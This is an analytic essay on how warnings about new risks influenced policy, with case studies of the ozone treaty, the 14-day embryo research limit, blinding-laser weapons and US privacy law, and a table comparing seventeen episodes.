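Congress still has not passed a general privacy law for companies. Bills in 2022 and 2024 never reached a vote of the full House, according to the law firm Wiley's *US House Introduces New National Privacy Framework* (2026). Meanwhile, 22 states have passed privacy laws, according to a count given by a Republican subcommittee chairman in June.

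House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026. The bill would change less for people than its title suggests, at least in states that already have strong privacy laws. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) describes its main provisions. People could correct or delete their data and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. Companies would need consent before using sensitive data, and could collect only the data reasonably necessary for their disclosed purposes. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the law, and individuals could not sue.

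The bill would also override state laws on the same subjects. Supporters say a single standard would spare companies a confusing patchwork of laws and protect people in states that have none. Fitzgerald answered that the bill was weaker than the weakest state law and would be worse than nothing. The bill's limit on collection would let a company gather whatever it liked as long as it disclosed the purpose in a policy that few people read. Cliff Bentz, an Oregon Republican, told the hearing that he often scrolls quickly through such policies and clicks "yes".

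The 1973 committee proposed that its code serve as a minimum and that laws giving people more protection stay in force. The parties now argue mostly about whether to accept that arrangement.

In September 2026, experts told Quinlan that Congress would probably not pass a privacy law that year (Quinlan, 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*). In November, the Democrats won both chambers (Bracy, 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). Rijo expects the result to disrupt Republican plans to override state privacy laws (Rijo, 2026, *Democrats win Congress*). Democrats will control the committees from January 2027, but a bill would still need a Republican president's signature.

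## Warnings that became binding law: the ozone layer and embryo research

Congress never acted on the Federal Trade Commission's warning about privacy, but two other warnings led to rules that have lasted for more than thirty years. In 1974 chemists warned that the gases in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has since joined a treaty that phases those gases out. In 1984 a British committee advised that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days, and Parliament made it a crime to do so. Both rules cover companies and private clinics, which a condition on research grants would not have covered.

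### A prediction from laboratory chemistry

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it is in the stratosphere, about 15 to 30 kilometers up, where it absorbs ultraviolet-B, the part of sunlight most responsible for skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers liked because they don't burn, corrode metal or poison people. By the early 1970s, CFCs were in refrigerators, foams and spray cans all over the world.

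In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* about where these gases end up. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift upward for decades. In the stratosphere, strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in a cycle:

1. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
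2. The chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

Each cycle turns one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into ordinary oxygen and leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so a single chlorine atom can repeat the cycle many thousands of times.

Nobody had yet observed a loss of ozone, but many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays, and in 1978 the US government banned the gases in nearly all spray cans. Spray cans had accounted for about half of the country's CFC use. Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted them. The ban was cheap because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or to pumps, which often cost less.

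### The stalled years and the Antarctic hole

The spray can ban removed the most visible use of CFCs, and public interest faded. CFC use in refrigeration, foam and the cleaning of electronic parts kept growing, so by the mid-1980s world output was back near its 1974 level. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed limits on these other uses in 1980, but the Reagan administration did not pursue them.

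Scientific estimates of ozone loss were also falling. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences expected CFCs to destroy about 16.5% of the ozone layer eventually. It cut this estimate to between 5% and 9% in 1982, and to between 2% and 4% in 1984.

The issue remained under consideration in the United States because Congress had told EPA in 1977 to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer, even without proof of harm. Morris (2021), in *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle*, credits a petition by the environmental lawyer Alan Miller with forcing EPA to adopt an action plan long before the science was certain.

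Abroad, 28 countries met in Vienna in March 1985 and agreed on a convention to share research. The convention set no limits on CFCs, which disappointed many people, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. But the delegates passed a resolution that let the UN's environment program begin talks on a binding protocol. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* points out that the meeting took place two months before anyone outside a small group knew about the ozone hole.

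In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by roughly 40% since the 1960s. The 1974 theory had predicted a slow loss in the upper stratosphere, not a sudden collapse over one continent in spring. Scientists later worked out that icy clouds in the polar winter convert chlorine into forms that destroy ozone quickly once the sun returns.

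Formal talks on a treaty opened in December 1986 and took nine months, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). EPA gave the American side a strong reason to agree. It projected 40 million more skin cancer cases and 800,000 more deaths in the United States over 88 years, according to an opinion column in Church Times. EPA also put the benefits to the country at more than a hundred times the costs. Some officials still objected. Newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, preferred hats and sunscreen to a treaty, and the ridicule that followed probably helped the treaty's supporters.

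### How governments tightened the limits

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and 46 countries signed it. Under its original text, industrial countries had to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs from 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries had ten more years.

Halving was a compromise, and many scientists thought it too little. It mattered less than it might have because the negotiators had included a revision procedure:

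1. At least every four years, panels of experts report on the science, the environmental effects and the available technology.
2. A government that wants a stricter limit or an earlier deadline sends in its proposal, which the treaty's secretariat circulates at least six months before the members meet.
3. The members try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide.
4. The decision binds every member, including any that voted against it, and usually takes effect six months after the official notice.

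Changes to most treaties bind only the governments that ratify them, and ratification can take years. The Montreal Protocol requires ratification to add a new chemical, but not to tighten the limit on one already listed. The adjustments of December 1995 were in force for all members by the following August (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996).

The voting rule also changed in 1990. At first, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals, which favored rich countries. An amendment published by the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, replaced that requirement with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other members, so neither group could impose a limit on the other.

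| Year | Meeting | Main change | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Montreal | Industrial countries to halve CFCs by 1999 | Original treaty |
| 1990 | London | Industrial countries to end CFCs by 2000 | Adjustment |
| 1992 | Copenhagen | Industrial countries to end CFCs by 1996 | Adjustment |
| 2007 | Montreal | End of HCFCs, the first substitutes, brought forward by ten years | Adjustment |
| 2016 | Kigali | Members to cut HFCs, later substitutes that warm the climate | Amendment |

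In *Nature* in 1996, Harry Slaper and colleagues estimated how these revisions would affect skin cancer in the United States and northwestern Europe. With no limits, skin cancer could have quadrupled by 2100. Under the 1987 limits it could still have doubled, but under the 1992 limits the increase would peak at almost 10% around 2060 and then decline. By this estimate, most people in those countries would have been far less protected if governments could not easily have revised the treaty.

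### Substitutes, producers, trade and money

Fewer than two dozen companies made nearly all of the world's CFCs, and Du Pont made about a quarter. Governments therefore had few firms to regulate, and each firm had a lot to gain if its competitors faced the same limits. In 1986 Du Pont came out in favor of international limits, partly because it feared that Congress would otherwise restrict American companies alone.

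Substitutes probably looked achievable enough for companies to accept a treaty, and the treaty then guaranteed a market for them. Church Times suggests that American industry dropped its opposition once it had developed a less harmful alternative, and perhaps because it feared lawsuits. But although chemists knew of suitable compounds in 1987, for many uses nobody was making them on a large scale. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), a review by about 230 scientists for the treaty's members, concludes that the controls themselves stimulated the development of substitutes.

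Trade rules made it costly to stay out of the treaty. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later had to ban products containing them too. The American who negotiated the trade article came from the government's trade office and was also responsible for the articles on limits and on developing countries, according to his oral history for ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections.

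China and India did not join under the trade rules alone, because they were expanding their production of refrigerators and saw no reason to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund that would pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, probably because of the fund. It still operates, and the Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money.

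### Harm avoided and recovery so far

Scientists estimate the effect of the treaty by running models of a world without it. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues assumed that production would have grown by 3% a year. In their model, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065, and a fair-skinned person in Washington would have sunburned in about five minutes. In its assessment, NOAA assumes growth of 3% to 3.5% and estimates that the treaty will have avoided 0.5 to 1 °C of global warming by mid-century, because CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases.

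These models probably exaggerate what the treaty achieved because they compare it with unlimited growth, which NOAA itself calls an extreme scenario. Even without a treaty, governments would almost certainly have acted after scientists proved in 1988 that CFCs were causing the hole. But they would have acted later and less uniformly, and because CFCs can stay in the air for a century, even a ten-year delay would have caused lasting damage.

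The members have phased out 99.5% of the controlled chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. It also found that ozone in the lower stratosphere outside the polar regions had shown no sign of recovery, although models simulate a small recovery. The full text of the next edition, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year.

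The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since the early 1990s, according to WMO (2026), the United Nations weather agency. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of about 25 million square kilometers. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually large polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. Newman calculated that the same weather would have produced a hole up to 3.5 million square kilometers larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

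Gaps in the treaty are slowing the recovery. It exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators expected little to leak and production to decline. A study in *Nature Communications* found that use of these chemicals rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% leaks, compared with the 0.5% assumed. The study estimates that this could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

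Enforcing the ozone treaty depends on measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which every country was supposed to have stopped making, were rising. They traced at least half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. The network of stations that detected the rise has large gaps, and at the November 2026 meeting governments could not agree on how to run new ones.

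### How much of it was foresight

The restrictions on spray cans were foresight in the strict sense, since they rested on a theory and nobody had measured any harm. The 1987 treaty is harder to classify. Benedick (2005), who led the American negotiators, told a Senate committee that most scientists at the time considered the Antarctic ozone hole an anomaly, possibly with a natural cause. The models predicted no global ozone loss for at least twenty years at existing emission levels, and measurements showed less ultraviolet light reaching the ground.

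Benedick has an interest in presenting the treaty as an act of precaution, but the dates support him on the science, since proof that CFCs caused the hole came in March 1988, six months after the signing. His account is weaker on the politics. The continent-sized hole alarmed the public whatever its cause, and governments that had refused any limits in March 1985 accepted a 50% cut thirty months later. Estimates of global ozone loss had not risen enough to explain that change. The cuts of 1990 and 1992 were plainly a response to observed harm.

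The early warning probably still saved governments several years. Because of the 1974 theory, chemists already suspected chlorine when the ozone hole appeared, and they could prove its role within three years. Diplomats already had a convention and permission to negotiate.

Damage to the ozone layer began before anyone predicted it. In *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) used climate models and estimated that modern satellites, had they existed, could first have detected the damage in 1957, in the upper stratosphere over the tropics. The main cause then was carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent in wide use by the 1930s. By 1974 the loss may have been detectable across nearly the whole upper stratosphere. Total ozone overhead had changed too little to detect before 1960, so the 1957 date assumes instruments that could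 measure each layer separately.

### The Warnock Committee and the fourteenth day

In July 1978 Lesley Brown gave birth in Oldham, England, to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body. IVF often produces more embryos than a woman can safely carry, and scientists wanted to study the spare ones to improve the technique. No British law covered embryos outside the body.

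In 1982 the British government asked a committee to advise on what the law should be. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired it, and its 16 members included doctors, lawyers, a theologian and the embryologist Anne McLaren. The committee considered how people ought to treat an embryo, without trying to settle when it becomes a person, and reported in July 1984. A majority wanted to allow research under license for up to 14 days after fertilization, not counting any time the embryo was frozen, and to make later research a crime.

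The biological reason for the limit was the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears at about day 15 and marks where the body's head-to-tail axis will be. Before then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to call it one individual. Some doctors preferred 17 days, when the nervous system starts to form, and others preferred the much later point at which an embryo might feel pain. The committee conceded that development is continuous and that no single stage matters more than the rest, but it thought the public needed a precise limit.

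The Warnock committee set the limit in days because an inspector can check a day count from a laboratory notebook. Embryos develop at slightly different speeds, so a rule tied to the primitive streak would have meant examining each one and arguing about what the microscope showed. Warnock later defended the limit by saying that everyone can count to 14.

Even so, seven of the 16 members dissented on embryo research. Three opposed it entirely, and four accepted research on spare embryos but not on embryos made for that purpose.

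An American ethics board had also proposed a 14-day limit, in 1979, but the federal government let the board lapse the next year and never adopted its advice. In Britain, by contrast, the department that had asked for the Warnock report remained responsible for preparing a law.

### From a near ban to a license

At first the report made a ban more likely. Enoch Powell, a member of Parliament who said the report had filled him with revulsion, introduced a bill that would have allowed people to create or keep an embryo only to help a particular woman have a child. In February 1985 the House of Commons backed it by 238 votes to 66. Opponents then used up the time available. On the day in June when the bill needed to advance, Dennis Skinner, a Labour member, began a long debate about the date of a by-election, and the bill failed.

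Supporters of research used the next five years well. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary authority that inspected clinics and applied the 14-day limit, so Parliament could see how licensing worked before it voted. Scientists, patients and sympathetic politicians founded a campaign called Progress, which put families with inherited diseases in touch with members of Parliament. Some scientists also began to call the embryo a "pre-embryo" during its first 14 days, which critics considered a trick to make research sound harmless.

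The government drafted two alternative clauses, one banning embryo research and one allowing it, and gave members of Parliament a free vote. A few days before the Commons decided, doctors at Hammersmith Hospital in London announced the first pregnancies from embryos tested for inherited disease, a technique developed through embryo research. On April 23, 1990, members voted to allow the research by 364 to 193.

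It is hard to tell how much the committee contributed to this reversal. Powell's bill failed for lack of time, and the Hammersmith pregnancies showed MPs a practical benefit of the research. But the 14-day limit, which the voluntary authority took from the committee's report, gave undecided MPs an option between a ban and no rules. Without the committee, Parliament could plausibly have banned embryo research in the mid-1980s, so the limit may have protected research more than it restricted it.

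The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created a licensing authority that began work in 1991. Every project that uses human embryos needs a license from the authority, for a purpose listed in the act. People who are neither doctors nor embryo researchers must hold the chair and a majority of the authority's seats. The act bans keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears, which the law treats as happening by the end of day 14 at the latest. Breaking this limit carries up to ten years in prison. More than a dozen countries have adopted a similar limit.

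### Proposals for 28 days

For 25 years the 14-day limit had almost no effect on research, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit.

Scientists who want to culture embryos for longer say that the body's basic layout and the beginnings of the heart form in the third and fourth weeks, when many miscarriages and birth defects originate. They add that researchers can rarely obtain embryos of that age. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research stopped forbidding longer culture and called for public discussion. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and the British licensing authority did the same in late 2024. The authority cannot make the change itself because the limit is in the act.

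The main objection to extending the limit to 28 days is that a limit does little to restrain research if it moves as soon as scientists reach it. People accepted embryo research in 1990 partly because they were promised a limit, and the case for 28 days could be made again for 40. Advocates reply that the committee set the number for its own time, and that Parliament widened the permitted purposes in 2001 and 2008 without losing control.

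The Montreal Protocol's members expected to revise their limits, but the British act has no procedure for reviewing its limit on embryo research. Changing it requires a new vote, and some supporters have been cautious because opponents could use that vote to try to restrict research further. The limit is also hard to apply to the embryo-like structures that scientists can now grow from stem cells, because these have no day of fertilization to count from. Since 2024, British researchers have relied on a voluntary code for them.

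### A weapon banned before use in war

Governments have occasionally banned a weapon before any army used it. By the 1980s, lasers that could burn the retina from hundreds of meters away were cheap, and light enough for a soldier to carry. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue at a Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross then met with eye specialists and military lawyers, and campaigned for a ban.

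In October 1995 governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol to an existing treaty on inhumane weapons. The protocol bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, and bans selling or giving them to anyone. It came into force in 1998.

The ban was easy to accept largely because it was narrow. Armies kept the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs, and the protocol does not prohibit blindness that these cause by accident. They could also keep lasers that dazzle people temporarily. Few governments had money or officials' careers invested in blinding weapons, and ordinary weapons could already do most of the same things. Commanders could see, too, that their enemies would soon be able to get a cheap, silent device of this kind.

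The forecast of harm was also unusually solid. Doctors knew from laboratory accidents what a laser does to an eye, and nobody had to be persuaded that blindness is terrible. By contrast, ozone negotiators had to act on a model of the upper atmosphere, and the Warnock Committee had to ask people to agree about the moral status of an embryo.

The protocol has no inspections, so it would be weak against a government determined to cheat. Its clearest effect was on the United States, which had resisted a ban. In September 1995 the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind permanently, and in October it canceled a rifle-mounted system that the Army had begun to buy. No army is known to have blinded soldiers on a large scale with lasers since then. That may be largely because the weapons have limited use, and no one can know how many countries would have bought them if the United States and China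 had begun selling them in the 1990s.

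## Which features went with influence

The ban on blinding lasers had so many advantages that we can't tell from it alone which ones mattered. Comparing it with other episodes helps, because some of them had only one of these advantages.

### Rules for the marks

The table below rates the influence of warnings on decisions and outcomes in seventeen episodes. A warning had high influence on decisions if it was a main reason for what a government, funder or firm decided. It had some influence if it was one reason among several, or if it changed only what people did voluntarily. Otherwise its influence was low. A warning had high influence on outcomes if it very probably made events turn out very differently, some influence if it probably made a limited difference, and low influence if it made little or no difference.

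The table also marks ten features. A feature counts if it was present when the client made its decision or, if nobody made a decision, within five years of the warning.

1. **Client.** A particular body had asked for the advice or taken on the job of responding to it, and that body, or the legislature it belonged to, could make the decision.
2. **Lever.** A statute, treaty, license, budget or funding condition bound most of the people whose conduct had to change. "Old" means that this power existed before the warning, and "new" means that it came afterwards.
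3. **Pending decision.** A vote, budget, negotiation or fixed deadline on the subject was already on the client's calendar when the warning arrived.
4. **Few actors.** A rule on fewer than a hundred organizations would have been enough.
5. **Substitute.** The people whose conduct had to change could keep most of what they valued by switching to something that already worked or soon would.
6. **Precise line.** Two inspectors looking at the same facts would usually agree on whether someone had broken the rule.
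7. **Revision procedure.** The rule came with a regular way to tighten or relax it.
8. **Constituency.** Organized groups outside the government and the expert community pressed for action.
9. **Accurate.** The harm or event in the warning happened, or later evidence indicates that it would have happened without action.
10. **Event.** Something sudden, apart from the warning itself, drew attention to the subject in the three years before the decision.

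A question mark means that the evidence is mixed or missing. The dates are those of the warnings.

| Episode | Decisions | Outcomes | Client | Lever | Pending | Few | Substitute | Line | Revision | Constituency | Accurate | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about fission, 1939 | Some | Low | – | – | – | ✓ | – | – | – | – | ? | – |
| Personal records, 1973 | Some | Low | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |
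| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | High | Low | ✓ | Old | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |
| CFCs in spray cans, 1974 | High | Some | ✓ | New | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Other uses of CFCs, 1980 | Low | Low | ✓ | Old | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – |
| Polygraph tests, 1983 | High | Some | ✓ | New | ? | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | ? | ✓ | – |
| Missile defense, 1984 | Low | Low | ✓ | Old | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | ✓ | – |
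| Embryo research, 1984 | High | Some | ✓ | New | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ? | ✓ |
| Ozone treaty, 1985 | High | High | ✓ | New | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Blinding lasers, 1986 | High | Some | ✓ | New | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Genetic discrimination, 1991 | Some | ? | – | New | – | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ? | – |
| Consent in family studies, 1991 | High | Some | ✓ | Old | – | – | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
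| Encryption and the Clipper chip, 1993 | High | Low | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | ? | ✓ |
| Online liability (Section 230), 1995 | High | High | ✓ | New | ✓ | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Year 2000 problem, mid-1990s | High | Some | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ? | – |
| Online privacy, 2000 | Low | Low | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | ? | ✓ | – |
| Edited human embryos, 2015 | Some | Low | – | – | – | – | ? | ✓ | – | – | ? | – |

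The ozone layer has three rows because governments responded to much the same science in three different ways. The next table shows how often each feature appears.

| Feature | 10 episodes with high influence on decisions | 7 other episodes | 8 episodes with high or some influence on outcomes | 9 other episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Lever, old or new | 8 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
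| Pending decision | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Few actors | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Substitute | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Precise line | 7 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Revision procedure | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Constituency | 7 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Accurate | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Event | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Every warning that strongly influenced decisions had a client that could act, but having such a client was not enough. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could have limited the other uses of CFCs after 1980, and Congress could have cut the missile defense budget, yet the warnings changed little in either case.

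Having few actors to regulate made almost no difference to whether an attempt to foresee risks had influence. This is surprising, because the small number of CFC makers clearly helped the ozone treaty. This is probably because a rule for two dozen companies is easy to enforce once governments want it, but the small number gives governments no reason to want it. Much the same few companies made CFCs in 1980 as in 1987, when the treaty was signed.

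Only the recombinant DNA rules and the ozone treaty had a revision procedure, and two cases are too few to tell whether having one helps a warning prevail. The clearest benefit came later, when new evidence led officials to relax the DNA rules and governments to tighten the treaty.

### Was a lever always present?

Eight of the ten episodes with high influence on decisions had a lever. However, seven of the eleven levers in the table are new. Most of those seven exist because a legislature or a group of governments did what the warning asked, so counting them as a cause of influence is partly circular.

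The four cases in which the power to act already existed are a fairer test. The National Institutes of Health used its powers over recombinant DNA work and over consent in family studies, but EPA did not use its power over CFCs, and Congress did not use its power over missile defense. Having the power to act was therefore not enough to ensure its use.

A lever seems to matter more after a decision than before it. Of the eight high-influence episodes with a lever, seven also changed outcomes. The exception is recombinant DNA, where there was probably no epidemic to prevent. The Clipper chip had strong official backing but no lever, and it failed.

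The Year 2000 problem is the exception, because most organizations repaired their computers to protect themselves, although no rule required them to. A warning may need some means of enforcement mainly when the people who must change what they do are not the ones who would be harmed.

### Did accurate warnings do better?

Accurate warnings were hardly better than the rest at changing decisions. Six of the ten accurate warnings had high influence, as did four of the seven whose accuracy is doubtful, untestable or known to be poor. All three warnings with low influence were accurate. The one plainly wrong warning, about recombinant DNA, stopped experiments around the world within weeks.

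Accuracy looks more important for outcomes, since it was present in six of the eight episodes that changed one. But this is true almost by definition, because people can only prevent a harm that would otherwise have happened.

One wrong warning among seventeen is probably an undercount, because people forget false alarms. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner systematically collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation of a harmless activity. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and scientists were later at least 67% confident that the suspected risk did not exist. About a third of the 88 cases involved real risks. In another third the science was unsettled, and in some of the others no government had acted.

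Only four passed the test: the American swine flu scare of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern leaf blight, a disease of corn. Most of these mistakes cost only money, but the swine flu response also led to some deaths.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not stop governments from taking precautions. The first claim is weaker than it sounds because scientists can seldom be 67% sure that something is harmless, so the test leaves many doubtful cases out of the count. The chapter also appeared in a European Environment Agency volume that argues for precaution. Still, Hansen and Tickner published their definition and full list, so a skeptic can recheck any case. Their four false alarms also confirm that a wrong warning can change a decision.

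### What advice needs before anyone will use it

Clients rarely know whether a warning is accurate. They have to judge whether to believe it. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, describe a research program that compared assessments of problems such as climate change, acid rain and the loss of species. The researchers began by studying the reports, but found that influence depended more on how scientists, officials and the people affected had worked together before and after publication. It also depended on three judgments by the potential users:

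- **Salience:** the information is relevant to a decision they have to make.
- **Credibility:** the facts and the reasoning are sound.
- **Legitimacy:** the process was fair and took account of the people with a stake in the matter.

Clark and his coauthors thought that an assessment had to do well enough on all three to have influence, and that even this did not guarantee it. Different users can judge the same assessment differently. Global assessments of climate change and biodiversity, for example, had much less influence in India than in developed countries.

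The Clipper chip lacked legitimacy. The White House found the warning about encryption credible and relevant, but customers did not trust the government's answer to it. Clark and colleagues also noticed that a step meant to strengthen credibility, relevance or legitimacy often weakened one of the others. Something similar happened with Asilomar. Inviting mostly scientists made a technical agreement possible, but the residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, then insisted on examining the question for themselves.

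Blair (2021), in *Toward More Effective Science and Technology Advice for Congress*, proposes six tests that overlap with these. Advice must be authoritative, objective and independent to be credible, and relevant, useful and timely to suit Congress. Blair has no separate test for legitimacy in the sense of hearing from the people affected, although the Congressional Research Service lists too little public input among the complaints against the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

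Blair's six tests explain some of OTA's failures, such as its slowness, but not why the office succeeded with lie detectors and failed with missile defense. Republicans did not think the missile defense reports were objective, but they objected partly to the conclusion. An adviser can meet all six tests and still tell the client something it does not want to hear. The tests are best used as a list of reasons good advice can fail to influence decisions.

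### Studies of ignored warnings

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) and an earlier volume from 2001 mostly examine warnings that governments ignored until people or the environment had suffered. The 2001 volume drew 12 lessons from 14 cases, including that governments should monitor health and the environment for longer, compare a risky product with its alternatives, use the knowledge of ordinary people, and avoid "paralysis by analysis".

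Most of the twelve lessons are about gathering and judging evidence. But according to a preface to the same volume, quoted in the European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making*, a lack of political will was "an even more important factor in these histories" than a lack of trusted information. If that is right, better appraisal alone would have led people to act on few of these warnings. The table fits this view, since the three warnings with the least influence were all accurate. The view is also compatible with that of Clark and his coauthors, who never claimed that good advice was sufficient.

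The seventh of the twelve lessons, to compare a product with its alternatives, is still useful because it is a way to find a substitute. In the table, having a substitute went with influence more consistently than any other feature except having a client.

### Studies of governing technology

RAND's 2024 study, by Vermeer, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It stresses lasting agreement on norms, cooperation between government and private groups, and the difference between physical things and information. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have acquired them, and one, South Africa, gave them up. Vermeer notes that efforts to stop the weapons' spread focused on things inspectors can track, such as uranium, test explosions and missiles. Encryption involved almost nothing that inspectors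 could track in this way.

The table supports the distinction. Five of its episodes involved attempts to control the spread or use of information: fission research, personal records, genetic test results, encryption and customer data. None of these attempts clearly changed outcomes. Consent in family studies is a partial exception, because the new guidance also covered publishing family trees. But that rule applied to scientists who needed a review board's approval.

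Agreement on norms is harder to use as an explanation of influence, because in at least one case the agreement depended on interests that later changed. In 1979 the National Security Agency opened talks with academics about secrecy in cryptography research, and the two sides agreed that some review was legitimate. Vermeer says the agreement collapsed as companies came to need encryption and felt excluded from decisions.

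Vermeer and the historians Aidinoff and Kaiser disagree about recombinant DNA. Vermeer credits a small community of researchers who shared norms and kept to technical questions of safety. Aidinoff and Kaiser, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, argue that self-policing is not enough. They want oversight to extend beyond researchers and reviews to be repeated as the technology changes. Vermeer's account explains the moratorium, but outside rules mattered more in the years of competition that followed.

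The later episodes support Aidinoff and Kaiser's case for outside control. The two attempts that relied on voluntary restraint throughout, over fission papers in 1939 and edited embryos in 2015, had little influence on outcomes. But Aidinoff and Kaiser's account of the polygraph is incomplete. They describe an unreliable technology that spread unchecked and cite OTA's estimate of more than a million hiring tests a year outside the federal government. They omit the 1988 law that stopped most employers from using the tests, which is one of the better examples of the outside control they recommend.

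Aidinoff and Kaiser show that the power to control a technology can do harm. After 1946, American law treated whole categories of nuclear information as secret as soon as anyone produced it. Officials used secrecy rules to deny accused scientists the evidence they needed to defend themselves, and secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bombs.

*Lessons from history* (Harding 2020) compares cases including the Warnock Committee on embryo research and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and its early conclusions stress political leadership and limited scope. The treaty set a few broad principles two years before anyone walked on the moon, and Harding thinks its modesty made agreement possible. But its drafters did not foresee private space companies, and its principles give little guidance about them. Harding's emphasis on limited scope supports Vermeer's point about narrow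 questions but conflicts with the European Environment Agency's advice to take full account of the values of different social groups. A narrow question makes agreement easier, but it also leaves more people feeling that they weren't consulted.

### Did foresight succeed only where it was cheap?

A simpler explanation is that governments act on a warning when doing so does little harm to powerful interests, and that the other features hardly matter. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) similarly argues that governments mostly obey their treaties, but often because they write treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway.

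*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) applies similar reasoning to two environmental treaties. Ozone loss and climate change are similar in that long-lived gases from many countries cause the harm, rich countries released most of them, and no country can solve the problem alone. Yet the United States led the effort to protect the ozone layer and rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

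Sunstein attributes the difference between the ozone and Kyoto treaties to what American officials believed each would cost and bring to their own country. The United States had so much to lose from ozone damage that it would have benefited from cutting CFCs even if no other country had done so. Influential analyses of Kyoto indicated that the United States would lose even if everyone complied. Legal Planet's *Climate change, ozone depletion and the New York Times* (2019) adds that rich countries began to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals before the treaty required it, and argues that the treaty was necessary to stop poorer countries from starting to produce the chemicals.

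Much in the table fits this explanation. All eight warnings whose targets had a substitute had high influence on decisions. The exemptions in three laws fit it even better, because they went to those with the most to lose or the most power to object. Congress restricted lie detector tests by private employers but not by security agencies. The Privacy Act of 1974 covered federal agencies and left out companies. The law on genetic discrimination took 17 years and does not apply to life insurers.

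The history of CFCs also contains the best evidence against it. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont, the largest producer, fought limits on spray cans in the 1970s. A spokesman said that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans and added $8 billion a year to the economy. The company still lost, as Johnson Wax, which made many household sprays, gave up CFCs in 1975, and other brands and then the government followed. DuPont and the other American makers lost an estimated 20% of the world market.

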